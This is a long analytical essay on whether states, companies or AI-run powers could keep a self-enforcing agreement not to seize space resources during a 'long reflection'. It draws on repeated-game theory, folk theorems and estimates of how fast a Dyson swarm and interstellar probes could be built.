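# Temptation and punishment in agreements not to seize the resources of space

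## The agreement and the condition for keeping it

In an agreement to leave space unclaimed, the states, companies and other bodies able to exploit resources beyond Earth would promise one another not to do so yet. Those resources are energy and matter, including the sunlight that misses the Earth, the planets and asteroids, and, further out, other stars. Large-scale expansion into space still looks remote to most governments. The case for considering the question early rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to AGI, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists races to grab offworld resources among the challenges this progress would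 bring.

### Why wait, and who would have to

The usual reason for waiting is to allow time for what philosophers call the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes it as a stage, beginning once humanity has more or less secured its own survival, when people take their time working out which future is best. The passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, show that Ord leaves the result open. Reflection might reach a true answer, or at least one that everybody would converge on under ideal conditions. If neither exists, the aim becomes to reconcile the remaining views as well as possible, and an endnote considers deals that divide up the galaxies. Ord guesses that this process deserves "centuries (or more)" before any major irreversible change.

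William MacAskill imagined a longer wait in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), with perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and making no move towards the stars in the meantime. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, reprints a second interview in which the figure is more like a million years, still very little compared with the time the stars have left to burn. Others expect AI to shorten the wait by doing much of the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that a few years of AI-assisted work might achieve more than people could in a thousand.

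EA Forum's *Long reflection* summarises an objection from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson that making humanity safe would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about matters such as space and global governance, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to consider. This seems right as an objection to separating the process into two stages, with safety first and reflection second. It is a weaker objection to an agreement about space resources alone, which powers could make while leaving much else unsettled.

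If a single power dominated all the others, waiting would depend only on its own restraint. Waiting is harder when there are several powers (states, blocs, companies or AI-run polities that can each act independently in space) and no government above them. If one of them breaks the agreement by seizing unclaimed resources first (a grab), only the other powers can punish it, whereas a firm that breaks a contract faces a court backed by police. In the second interview, MacAskill floated the idea of giving each living person an equal slice of the universe, but left open whether anyone could enforce such a division far into the future.

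AI could provide the enforcer that the agreement lacks. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes treaties that AGI systems would uphold, with each side verifying that all military and law-enforcement AIs on both sides had the treaty's terms among their goals. This would require advances in reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. Without such an enforcer, the agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that at every point during the wait, every power must expect to do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it.

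Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends delaying space settlement and restricting resource grabs. It is fairly hopeful about agreements to hold back growth, suggesting that many could work as iterated prisoners' dilemmas in which both sides settle into stable cooperation. Game theory gives an exact condition for such cooperation to be stable.

### Repetition, patience and the worst the others can do

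A repeated game is the economist's basic model of a long relationship. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a fixed group of players who play the same game, called the stage game, over and over. Nothing physically connects one round to the next, but the players remember what others did and can base their own actions on it.

How much the future counts depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, the same payoff a period later is worth δ², and so on. Receiving v in every period for ever is therefore worth

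v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ).

Theorists usually multiply such totals by 1 − δ, as Manea (2016) does in *Repeated Games*. This puts the totals back on the scale of a single period, so a payoff of v in every period forever counts as v.

δ can fall short of 1 because a power is impatient or because the relationship may end for outside reasons. A power that cares about the year 3000 as much as about next year, but sees a 1% chance each year that the arrangement collapses anyway, should act as if δ were 0.99. δ also depends on the length of a period, which here is best read as the time an offender has before the others respond, so slow detection lowers δ. For example, an annual discount factor of 0.98 becomes about 0.82 if the response takes a decade.

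A trigger strategy is a plan to cooperate until somebody breaks the agreement and then switch to punishment. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, the punishment never ends. Under a grim trigger in space, all the powers leave the resources alone and continue to deal with one another until one of them seizes some. The others then punish the offender permanently, as severely as they had resolved to.

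How badly can they treat it? The answer is the minmax value, which Manea defines as the lowest payoff a player's opponents can hold it to when it anticipates what they will do. In symbols, for player i with payoff function u,

minmax value of i = min over the others' actions [ max over i's own actions u(i's action, the others' actions) ].

The maximum is taken inside the minimum because the target can respond. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the second player always shows the same side, the first can match it and win 1 every time. If the second player tosses the coin instead, the first averages 0 whichever side they show, so 0 is the first player's minmax value.

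No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player less than this, since the player could always ignore the long run and make its best reply in each period separately. (Opponents who coordinate through a signal hidden from the target can sometimes push it lower; the standard results set that possibility aside.)

The minmax value for a power that has seized resources is the most it can still get when all the others act to leave it with as little as possible. Under *defence dominance*, holding a resource takes much less effort than taking it from its holder. Forethought thinks this might be true of star systems, though how well the evidence supports the idea is a separate question. *Withheld cooperation* is punishment without force, by refusing trade, knowledge, joint projects and further agreements. Where defence dominance is strong, an attack is unlikely to achieve much, and withholding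 cooperation may be the only punishment available. The minmax value is then whatever the offender can make of its holdings alone.

### The incentive constraint

Suppose keeping the agreement gives a power v each period. This is the flow value of cooperation, and it covers the power's ordinary dealings with the rest as well as the agreement itself. Breaking it gives d in the period of the breach and w in every period afterwards. On the per-period scale, keeping is worth v and breaking is worth (1 − δ)d + δw, so the power keeps its promise if

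v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δw.

Writing v on the left as (1 − δ)v + δv and collecting terms gives the incentive constraint:

**(1 − δ)(d − v) ≤ δ(v − w).**

The left side is the temptation, d − v, weighted by the single period in which the power enjoys it. The right side is the loss from punishment, v − w, weighted by all the periods after that. The other powers determine w by how they punish, but they cannot push it below the minmax value. Setting w to the minmax value therefore makes the loss from punishment as large as possible, and if the inequality still fails, no punishment within the repeated game can sustain the agreement.

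Solving for δ gives the least patience that will do, provided d is greater than v and v greater than w:

δ ≥ (d − v) / (d − w).

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two powers each decide every period whether to keep or break the agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3. If only one breaks it, that power gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 1. After a breach, the injured power breaks the agreement in every later period. The offender's best response is to do the same, so w = 1, which is also the minmax value. The temptation is 5 − 3 = 2 and the loss per period is 3 − 1 = 2. The agreement therefore holds if δ is at least 2/4, or 0.5, which means that each power values a payoff next period at least half as much as the same payoff now.

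If the payoff from a breach is 101 instead of 5 and nothing else changes, the temptation rises to 98. The punishment still reduces the payoff by 2 per period, so δ must be at least 98/100, or 0.98.

If d is 5 again but the punishment is weaker, so that the offender gets 2.9 a period afterwards, it loses only 0.1 a period when cooperation ends. The required δ is then 2/2.1, about 0.95, even though the breach yields no more than in the original game.

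| Change | v | d | w | Temptation (d − v) | Loss per period (v − w) | Least δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Larger temptation | 3 | 101 | 1 | 98 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Weaker punishment | 3 | 5 | 2.9 | 2 | 0.1 | about 0.952 |
| Both changes | 3 | 101 | 2.9 | 98 | 0.1 | about 0.999 |

Only the ratio of temptation to loss, (d − v)/(v − w), matters. Rearranging the constraint shows that δ/(1 − δ), the present value of one unit in every future period, must be at least this ratio. The ratio is 1 in the original game, 49 with the larger temptation, 20 with the weaker punishment and 980 with both. The combination is the main concern in space, where the prize could be enormous and the offender might hardly need anyone else.

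Some δ below 1 satisfies the formula however large the ratio is, but a large ratio requires a δ very close to 1. Forethought notes that the Sun emits about a billion times the energy that falls on the Earth. A billion times the energy need not be worth a billion times as much to the power that gets it, but if the temptation were a billion times the annual loss, the agreement would hold only with a δ of at least about 0.999999999. A very long-lived and patient power might care about the future to that degree. But δ also includes the chance that the relationship ends for outside reasons, and that chance would have to be below one in a billion each year, which would be hard for any political arrangement to achieve.

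Patience does not help if w is at least as high as v, because the right side is then zero or negative and any positive temptation is enough to break the agreement. The constraint also has to hold for every power separately, and throughout the wait. It is most likely to fail for the power with the most to gain and the least to lose, at the moment when that power's position is strongest. A reflection lasting thousands of years leaves room for many such moments.

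### What the folk theorems prove

Game theorists knew by the 1950s that sufficiently patient players could sustain cooperation in this way, but nobody had published a proof, so the results became known as folk theorems. James Friedman published a version in 1971. It uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Friedman showed that for any feasible payoffs that give every player more than it gets in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game, the repeated game has an equilibrium that delivers those payoffs if δ is high enough. The proof uses a trigger strategy in which the players respond to any breach by reverting to the stage-game equilibrium for good. The threat is believable because no player can do better by departing from it once the others have switched. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the punishment is that both powers break the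 agreement for ever. This holds each to its minmax value, so no harsher punishment is possible.

In other games, the other players could punish an offender more harshly than by reverting to a one-shot equilibrium, but only by hurting themselves. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, asked whether such threats could be believable. If players promise to hold an offender to its minmax value for ever, its losses outweigh its momentary gain, but the punishers may prefer not to carry out the threat. Punishing anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish them, and so on, does not always solve this. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, the punisher gets −2 in each period of punishment while the offender gets 0, so each further layer of punishment has to be longer than the last. With any discounting at all,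 the far end of a long punishment is too distant to deter anyone.

Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is a limited punishment. After a breach, both players hold down each other's payoffs for a set number of periods and then return to cooperation. Any departure during the punishment restarts it. The prospect of returning to cooperation gives both players a reason to complete the punishment. With three or more players, the others hold the offender to its minmax value long enough to wipe out its gain, and afterwards receive slightly more than they otherwise would have, as a reward for carrying out the punishment. Using these punishments, Fudenberg and Maskin proved that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that exceed everyone's minmax values.

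The reward scheme requires "full dimensionality", which means roughly that one player's payoff can be varied without determining everyone else's. For example, in a game where three players always receive identical payoffs, the minmax value is 0, yet no believable plan can hold the average payoff below 1/4, because nobody can punish one player without suffering the same punishment. Powers with closely tied economies might face a milder version of this problem. Even if the mathematics permits a costly punishment, they may not carry it out.

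These theorems show only what can happen. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is also an equilibrium for both powers to break the agreement in every period, whatever δ is. Wolitzky notes that analysts sometimes assume players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. So meeting the incentive constraint makes it possible to keep the agreement, and failing it makes that impossible, at least among powers that act on these payoffs.

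A long reflection is supposed to end, which creates a further difficulty. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, since no punishment can follow. Players who expect defection in the last round have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Fixing the closing date in advance would therefore be risky if the powers had nothing else at stake with one another. An uncertain date avoids this problem. So do trade and other dealings that will continue after the reflection ends, because the powers can still withdraw them as punishment.

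All of this assumes that the players face the same game again after a breach. The offender in the prisoner's dilemma collects its 5 once. In the next period it has the same two choices and the same payoffs as before, and the breach has changed only what the other player remembers. The gain from a breach therefore counts for one period only, so a sufficiently patient player always does better by keeping the agreement.

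Forethought's example of a stable agreement fits this well enough. The United States pledges to limit the new power generation it builds each year, and China reciprocates. If one side overbuilds, the other can see it and build more the following year, and the contest resumes on nearly the old terms. But Forethought warns in the same essay that seizing resources within the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, with no need for military action. Such an offender would not return to the old game, because its seized resources would keep yielding benefits in every later period. Patience would therefore add to the temptation as well as the punishment, and the seized resources would raise the value of w that the other powers were relying on to deter the offender. Wolitzky lists models with this kind of link between periods separately, as stochastic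 games, and the folk theorems of Friedman and of Fudenberg and Maskin do not cover them.

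## How much one power could seize, and how fast

The temptation to break the agreement depends on how much there is to take and how much of it one power could hold before the others responded. Watts and galaxies are rough measures of both, but they don't measure how much a power would value having more.

### Sunlight and the planet Mercury

Most of the energy available in the solar system is sunlight. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts and the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, or about one part in two billion. (Forethought gives the fraction as "two-billionths", which is about four times too high, but its argument does not depend on the difference.) A power that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would have two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and more than 30 billion times the roughly 12 trillion watts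 that humanity now uses.

Forethought compares a grab on this scale with Russia's growth from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire with 50 times the territory by 1900. Russia grew partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours, and the modern Russian state is still powerful largely because of the land it gained then. The first power to establish industry in space would have a further advantage, because its rivals would still have to lift their equipment out of the Earth's gravity.

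To collect sunlight on this scale, a power would build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how to build one by taking Mercury apart. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that dig up material and throw it into space, where factories turn half of it into collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, and that each collector takes five years to build and position. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

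Energy hardly limits this process. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, and a square metre of collector weighs about four kilograms. Even allowing for waste material and other uses of energy, a collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun would take less than three days to replace the energy used on it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* describes this energy payback time as a limit on growth, since an economy that runs on solar panels cannot grow faster than the panels can generate the energy needed to make copies of themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows much more slowly than this limit allows because each new collector takes five years to arrive. Their figures imply a doubling about every eight or nine months once growth settles down. Faster manufacturing would shorten that considerably, although the calculation assumes that the mining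 and manufacturing equipment is available.

### From a head start to a share

Suppose two powers begin with equal investments and build in the same way, each doubling its collectors every D years. If one starts L years before the other, it will have 2^(L/D) times as many collectors as its rival for as long as both keep growing. When they run out of sunlight or material, the leader's seized share is

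f = 2^(L/D) / (1 + 2^(L/D)).

| Doubling time | One-month lead | One-year lead | Four-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 51% | 67% | 94% |
| Six months | 53% | 80% | 99.6% |
| One month | 67% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

More rivals would reduce the offender's share. If four powers responded at the same time, a lead of one doubling time would give the offender a third of the total, compared with a fifth if all five had started together.

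A latecomer could make up for lost time by starting bigger. Suppose the leader's collectors cover 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five, roughly the pace that Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions imply. If the leader began with $1 billion of equipment, a rival starting four years later would need $80 billion of equipment to draw level, and one starting five years later would need $150 billion. Either rival would have to manufacture and launch everything at once. A large economy might manage this after four years, but probably not after ten. A latecomer might also build closer to the Sun and shade the leader's collectors, so the formula is only a rough guide to the value of an undisturbed head start.

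Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who posts on the EA Forum as kokotajlod, expects that a swarm could be built much faster than in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Mercury's mass is roughly 10²³ kilograms, so a starting colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to match it. That takes about 47 doublings, or about four years if the colony doubled every month. Kokotajlo acknowledges that this ignores constraints such as getting rid of waste heat.

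The doubling time is the quantity that matters most in the table, but there is very little evidence on whether one month is realistic, and most of it concerns industry on Earth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, infers from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year without any further breakthroughs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that nanotechnology could eventually bring the doubling time for physical labour down to days or weeks. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, cite a separate analysis by Binder of a minimal solar power system built by abundant robot labour, which could double in weeks. They can think of no other public example of somebody working through the engineering of a future technology with explicit assumptions about AI labour.

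Kokotajlo also doubts that rivals would let one power get ahead. A power able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and every power with the technology would be trying to grow as fast as possible. None would choose to wait, because a one-year delay would be decisive.

This is persuasive for an open race. Under an agreement to leave space alone, however, the powers that keep their promise are deliberately waiting, so the offender's lead is the time they take to notice and start building. It helps if they have kept growing on Earth, because they can start with a larger investment, but the faster industry can grow, the less time they have to respond. A one-month lead over one equal rival gains the offender almost nothing if industry doubles every year, but gives it two-thirds of the total if industry doubles every month.

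### Ten billion probes

A power with a Dyson swarm could go on to claim other stars. Forethought estimates that humanity could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The energy needed for each probe is

kinetic energy = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 99% of c, γ is about 7.09, so a one-kilogram probe needs 6.09 × (9 × 10¹⁶) joules, or about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules. Ten billion one-kilogram probes need 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules, which the Sun emits in about 14 seconds.

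Armstrong and Sandberg calculate a launch time of about 24 minutes for probes of the same mass and speed. They target 4.1 billion galaxies but send 40 probes to each, because dust could destroy all but about one in thirty on the longest journeys. This requires 165 billion probes instead of 10 billion, which multiplies the launch time by about 16. They also assume that the swarm captures only a third of the Sun's energy and that the launchers lose half of what they receive, which multiplies the time by another six. Together, these two factors account for the difference between the estimates.

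Armstrong and Sandberg suggest sending one-kilogram probes without braking rockets to the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe would have slowed them by the time they arrived. They also consider heavier probes with rockets. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself, and eventually a whole industry, from local material.

| Braking method | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
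|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 kg | 99% of c | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% of c | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% of c | 760 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% of c | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |

The launch times assume that the whole swarm is used only for launching probes, and they depend heavily on the size of the replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 30 grams partly by analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into large structures using sunlight and local material. The 500-tonne figure comes from a conservative design published in 1980. If a replicator had to be that heavy, launching probes to every reachable galaxy could take as long as the long reflection would last under some proposals, and the other powers would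 have centuries to react. With a 30-gram replicator, the launch could be over within a day.

The volume of space a probe can reach rises with the cube of its speed. Ord calculates that a civilisation limited to 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at nearly the speed of light.

### Why the others could not simply catch up

Once an offender has launched a fast probe, the other powers have few ways to reverse the decision. Suppose the probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, and they discover the launch a year later and order it to return. Their signal gains only a hundredth of a light-year on the probe each year, and reaches it 99 light-years from home. Even then, the probe can stop only if it was designed to accept the order and has enough fuel.

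A pursuing probe has the same difficulty. If the first probe travels at a fraction v of the speed of light and leaves L years early, nothing can catch it within

Lv / (1 − v) light-years.

If a probe travels at 99% of the speed of light, no rival launched a year later can catch it within its first 99 light-years. Forethought notes that such a probe could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade, so the rival could not get to any of them first. At half the speed of light, a one-year lead protects the probe for only one light-year, less than a quarter of the way to the nearest star.

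Over longer distances, a faster probe can overtake a slower one launched earlier. A probe launched a year later at 99.9% of the speed of light would pass the first after about 110 light-years, though it would need about three and a half times as much launch energy per kilogram. Over a million light-years, it would arrive about 9,000 years ahead. A few years' head start can therefore secure nearby stars, but not distant galaxies, unless the first probes already travel about as fast as any probe can.

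The Sun's energy could matter more in that contest than an early launch. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the one with more resources completely preempts the other. Sandberg also finds that an effective strategy is to expand nearby at a lower speed first, then use the extra resources to expand far away at high speed. A power that seized most of the solar system could follow this strategy even if a rival had launched the first interstellar probe.

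While technology is still improving, a power has a selfish reason to wait. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) discusses the risk that a later, faster probe will overtake one launched today. It cites a 2006 result by Kennedy that if travel speeds grow exponentially, there is a launch date that minimizes the total of waiting time and travel time. But speeds cannot keep doubling as they approach the speed of light. A power that can already travel at 99% of that speed could shorten its journeys by at most 1% by waiting. This reason for restraint therefore weakens as probes get faster and a grab becomes more effective.

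### A larger share or an earlier start

A power that seizes space resources starts using them sooner than it would have under the agreement and ends up with a larger share. One of these gains is much larger than the other.

Let R₀ be the resources within reach today, and R_T the resources still within reach after a wait of T years. Keeping the agreement gives the power its agreed share s of R_T. A grab today gives it the seized share f of R₀. The difference is

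fR₀ − sR_T = (f − s)R₀ + s(R₀ − R_T).

The first term on the right is the gain from a larger share. The second is what the agreed share loses because everybody waited.

Ord estimates that the region of the universe humanity could affect shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, about three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach pass permanently out of reach each year. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, and 100 million years about 2%. The losses become serious only with much longer delays, such as about 20% after a billion years.

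Suppose five powers agree on equal shares, so that s is 0.2, and one of them could seize 0.9 of everything. If the wait lasts 10,000 years, that power would gain 0.7 of R₀ from taking a larger share and 0.2 times about two millionths, or 0.0000004, of R₀ from starting earlier. The ratio of the first gain to the second is nearly two million. Even if the wait lasts a million years, the ratio is more than 17,000.

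Delay would lose three galaxies a year, which is an enormous loss in absolute terms but a tiny share of the total. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what a civilisation eventually achieved, by one part in five billion. He had used the same estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) to argue against a "desperate rush" to develop intergalactic travel.

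This calculation includes only what humanity loses permanently. An impatient power would also mind going without the Sun's energy during the wait, even if plenty remained afterwards. But a patient power that trusted the others to give it its share would have only extremely weak physical reasons to hurry. The temptation comes almost entirely from the chance to take other powers' shares.

### The most tempting moment

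The share that a power could seize will change during the reflection. One power might develop faster-growing industry or better launchers a few years before the rest, then lose its advantage as they caught up. During those years it could expect a much larger f than usual, while its agreed share stayed the same.

Cartels face a similar problem when demand changes. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986) studies firms that keep prices high by threatening a price war against anyone who undercuts them. In its basic model, each period's demand is independent of the last, so a boom raises the immediate gain from undercutting but not the future profits put at risk. The cartel is therefore hardest to hold together when demand is highest.

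Suppose two firms share a profit of 100 in an ordinary period and 200 in a boom, and the two are equally likely. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 50 or 100, or 75 on average. One that undercuts takes the whole profit for a single period and then gets nothing, so its immediate gain is also 50 or 100. If δ is 0.5, the future profits it gives up are worth 75 today. That is enough to deter undercutting in an ordinary period but not in a boom, so the agreement would fail in the first boom. Anyone who checked the incentive constraint using averages would miss this and conclude that the agreement could just hold, because the average gain from undercutting is also 75.

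Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel can survive by charging less during booms, which leaves less profit for an undercutter to take. In the example, the firms would have to limit their combined profit in a boom to 100, half of what they could otherwise earn. Powers waiting to settle space have no obvious equivalent to cutting the price, since they cannot temporarily reduce the Sun's output. They would need some other way to reduce what the leader could gain, or increase what it would lose, before its lead became large enough to tempt it.

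A temporary lead may also tempt a power to break an agreement more than a boom tempts a firm. The firm can expect other booms, but a power that expects its rivals to catch up may think it will never have such a good opportunity again.

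## Why patience is not enough when the gain is permanent

In the standard incentive constraint, (1 − δ)(d − v) ≤ δ(v − w), an offender's payoff falls from d to w after the period of the breach. A power that seizes most of the Sun's energy for good faces no such drop. If it gets w from the first period onwards, d equals w and the constraint reduces to

v ≥ w.

If a power can do better alone with what it has seized than it does under the agreement, it gains by breaking the agreement, however much it cares about the future (that is, however high its discount factor).

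### The constraint over a long wait

Patience still has some effect, because an agreement to wait yields different amounts at different times. Suppose the reflection lasts T periods, and a power gets r in each of them from its existing resources and its dealings with the others. The powers then divide up space and continue to cooperate, and this power gets c(s) per period from its agreed share s. If it instead seizes a share f today, it gets w(f) per period from now on, without any help from the others.

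On the per-period scale, the T periods of waiting have a combined weight of 1 − δ^T and all later periods have a combined weight of δ^T. The power keeps the agreement if

**(1 − δ^T) r + δ^T c(s) ≥ w(f).**

The left side is a weighted average of r and c(s), so it always lies between them. If w(f) also lies between them, with r the smallest of the three, a patient power will keep the agreement and an impatient one will not. The least δ that will do satisfies

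δ^T = (w(f) − r) / (c(s) − r).

If w(f) is larger than both r and c(s), no weighted average of the two can reach it, and no δ is high enough.

This can happen even when the punishment is large. Suppose two powers agree to take half of space each, and cooperation adds 50% to whatever a power gets from its resources. If all the resources are worth 1 without cooperation, each power expects 0.75 after the reflection. One of them could seize 0.9. Those holdings would be worth 1.35 with the other's cooperation, so the offender loses a third of what it might have had when that cooperation ends. But it still gets 0.9 in every period, which is more than the 0.75 it would get by keeping the agreement.

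### How much cooperation has to be worth

These figures assume that a power's payoff is proportional to its resources. Powers may not value resources in that way, but the assumption gives a simple condition. An offender gets f, while a power that keeps the agreement eventually gets (1 + k)s, where k is the cooperation premium. For a power so patient that the wait hardly matters, the constraint becomes

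**(1 + k)s ≥ f**, or k ≥ f/s − 1.

If two powers have equal agreed shares and one of them could seize 0.9 of everything, k must be at least 0.8. If ten powers have equal shares and one could seize half, k must be at least 4, which means each power would have to get five times as much from its resources with the others' cooperation as without it. That is a large gain to expect from trade and shared knowledge among powers that can supply themselves.

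The offender has the same head start in both examples. By the time its rivals respond, it has nine times as many solar collectors as each of them, which takes just over three doublings. Against one rival, that gives it 9/10 of the total. Against nine rivals that all respond at once, it gets 9/18, or half. More generally, if there are n equal powers and the offender has M times as many collectors as each rival,

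f = M / (M + n − 1), so k must be at least nM / (M + n − 1) − 1.

| Offender's size relative to each rival | 2 powers | 5 powers | 10 powers | Very many powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 9 times | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 times | 0.88 | 3 | 5.4 | 15 |

*Cooperation premium (k) needed to deter a very patient power*

The premium rises with the number of powers because each new member reduces the agreed shares by more than it reduces what an offender could take. Two powers never need a k above 1, since the whole of space is only twice half of it, but ten powers might need a k of almost 9. The required premium never exceeds M − 1, however many powers there are, so a large group could still hold together if its members responded before the offender had doubled.

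Unequal shares help only if some powers could seize more than others. Each power's (1 + k)s must be at least its f, and the agreed shares cannot add up to more than 1, so 1 + k must be at least the sum of what each power could seize by acting alone. If each of ten powers could seize half, that sum is 5, and k must be at least 4 however they divide the resources. If one could seize half and the other nine only a tenth each, the sum is 1.4. A k of 0.4 would be enough, provided the strongest power got about 36% of the total.

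### How much patience the wait requires

Suppose two powers have a k of 1 and equal agreed shares, and either could seize 0.9. Each can look forward to (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 1 per period after the reflection, compared with 0.9 from a grab. If r is close to zero, because resources on Earth are tiny compared with those in space, a power will wait only if

δ^T ≥ 0.9.

For a reflection of 1,000 years, δ must be at least 0.9^(1/1,000), or about 0.999895, which means the power must discount the future by no more than about 0.0105% a year. This limit is roughly ten times higher for a reflection of 100 years and ten times lower for one of 10,000 years. A power that discounted the future by 1% a year would wait at most about ten and a half years.

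A larger premium makes less difference than one might expect. If k were 2, each power would eventually get 1.5, two-thirds more than it could get from a grab. Over 1,000 years, the highest discount rate it could have and still keep the agreement would be only about 0.05%.

A very long reflection therefore needs both a large cooperation premium and powers that hardly discount the future. Some powers might be that patient, especially if AI systems ran them and could expect to last as long as the resources did. But if k were below 0.8 in this example, even these patient powers would break the agreement.

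### Folk theorems for games that change

Game theorists have proved folk theorems for some stochastic games, in which payoffs in each period depend on a state, such as the technology or capital that firms have built up, and the players' actions can influence the next state. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved one for players who can see one another's actions. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009; final version 2011), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, extended it to players who have to infer those actions from imperfect public signals.

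These results apply to the agreement only if the state in which the game starts stops mattering as the players become very patient. One way to guarantee this is irreducibility. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) calls a game irreducible if no single player can prevent it from reaching any of its states. Whatever that player does, the others can act in a way that gives the game some chance of getting from its present state to any other.

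They give the example of firms that gain know-how when they make sales and gradually lose it through "organizational forgetting", so no firm can make its lead permanent. The cartel that faces booms and slumps also satisfies the condition, because demand rises and falls whatever the firms do. That cartel's agreement can hold if the firms are patient enough. In the earlier example, it failed in a boom with a δ of 0.5, but it would hold if δ were at least about 0.57.

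The possibility of return matters because, as *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* notes, the discounted time it takes to move between states shrinks to zero as players become more patient. Suppose the other powers need 50 years to undo a breach. Those years make up about 39% of the value of the whole future to a power with a discount rate of 1% a year, but only 0.5% to one with a rate of 0.01%. The second power would gain little from a 50-year advantage. If nobody can ever undo the breach, greater patience does not make the advantage less important.

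An irreversible grab violates irreducibility because the other powers cannot return the resources to their unclaimed state. It also violates the weaker assumption used by Hörner and colleagues that, as the powers become more patient, the set of possible equilibrium payoffs becomes the same from every starting state. If power A has seized 0.9 of the resources, nobody can hold its payoff below 0.9. If power B had seized 0.9 instead, B could refuse to cooperate and leave A with 0.1. A payoff of 0.1 for A is therefore possible in equilibrium after B's grab but not after A's own, so the two sets differ even for extremely patient powers.

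Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that, without irreducibility, any one-shot game can be the first period of an infinitely long stochastic game that then enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. Two players might face a prisoner's dilemma in the first period and then have no more decisions to make. Although this game never ends, neither player can punish a breach, so patience cannot make them cooperate.

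Because the assumption fails, patience no longer guarantees an agreement about space, though one may still be possible. Hörner and colleagues also derive a formula for the payoffs that patient players can sustain from every starting state in games with permanent changes. It includes only payoffs that give each player at least its minmax value in every state. For a power that could make a grab, the highest of those values is f, which leads back to the condition (1 + k)s ≥ f.

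Irreversible moves can limit what patient players achieve, even when the moves are cooperative. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never reduce it. Each can punish the other only by refusing to go further, and this threat weakens as less cooperation remains to withhold. When payoffs are smooth, cooperation rises gradually and stops short of the efficient level, no matter how little the players discount the future. The same problem could affect powers that tried to divide space in small steps.

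### When patience encourages a breach

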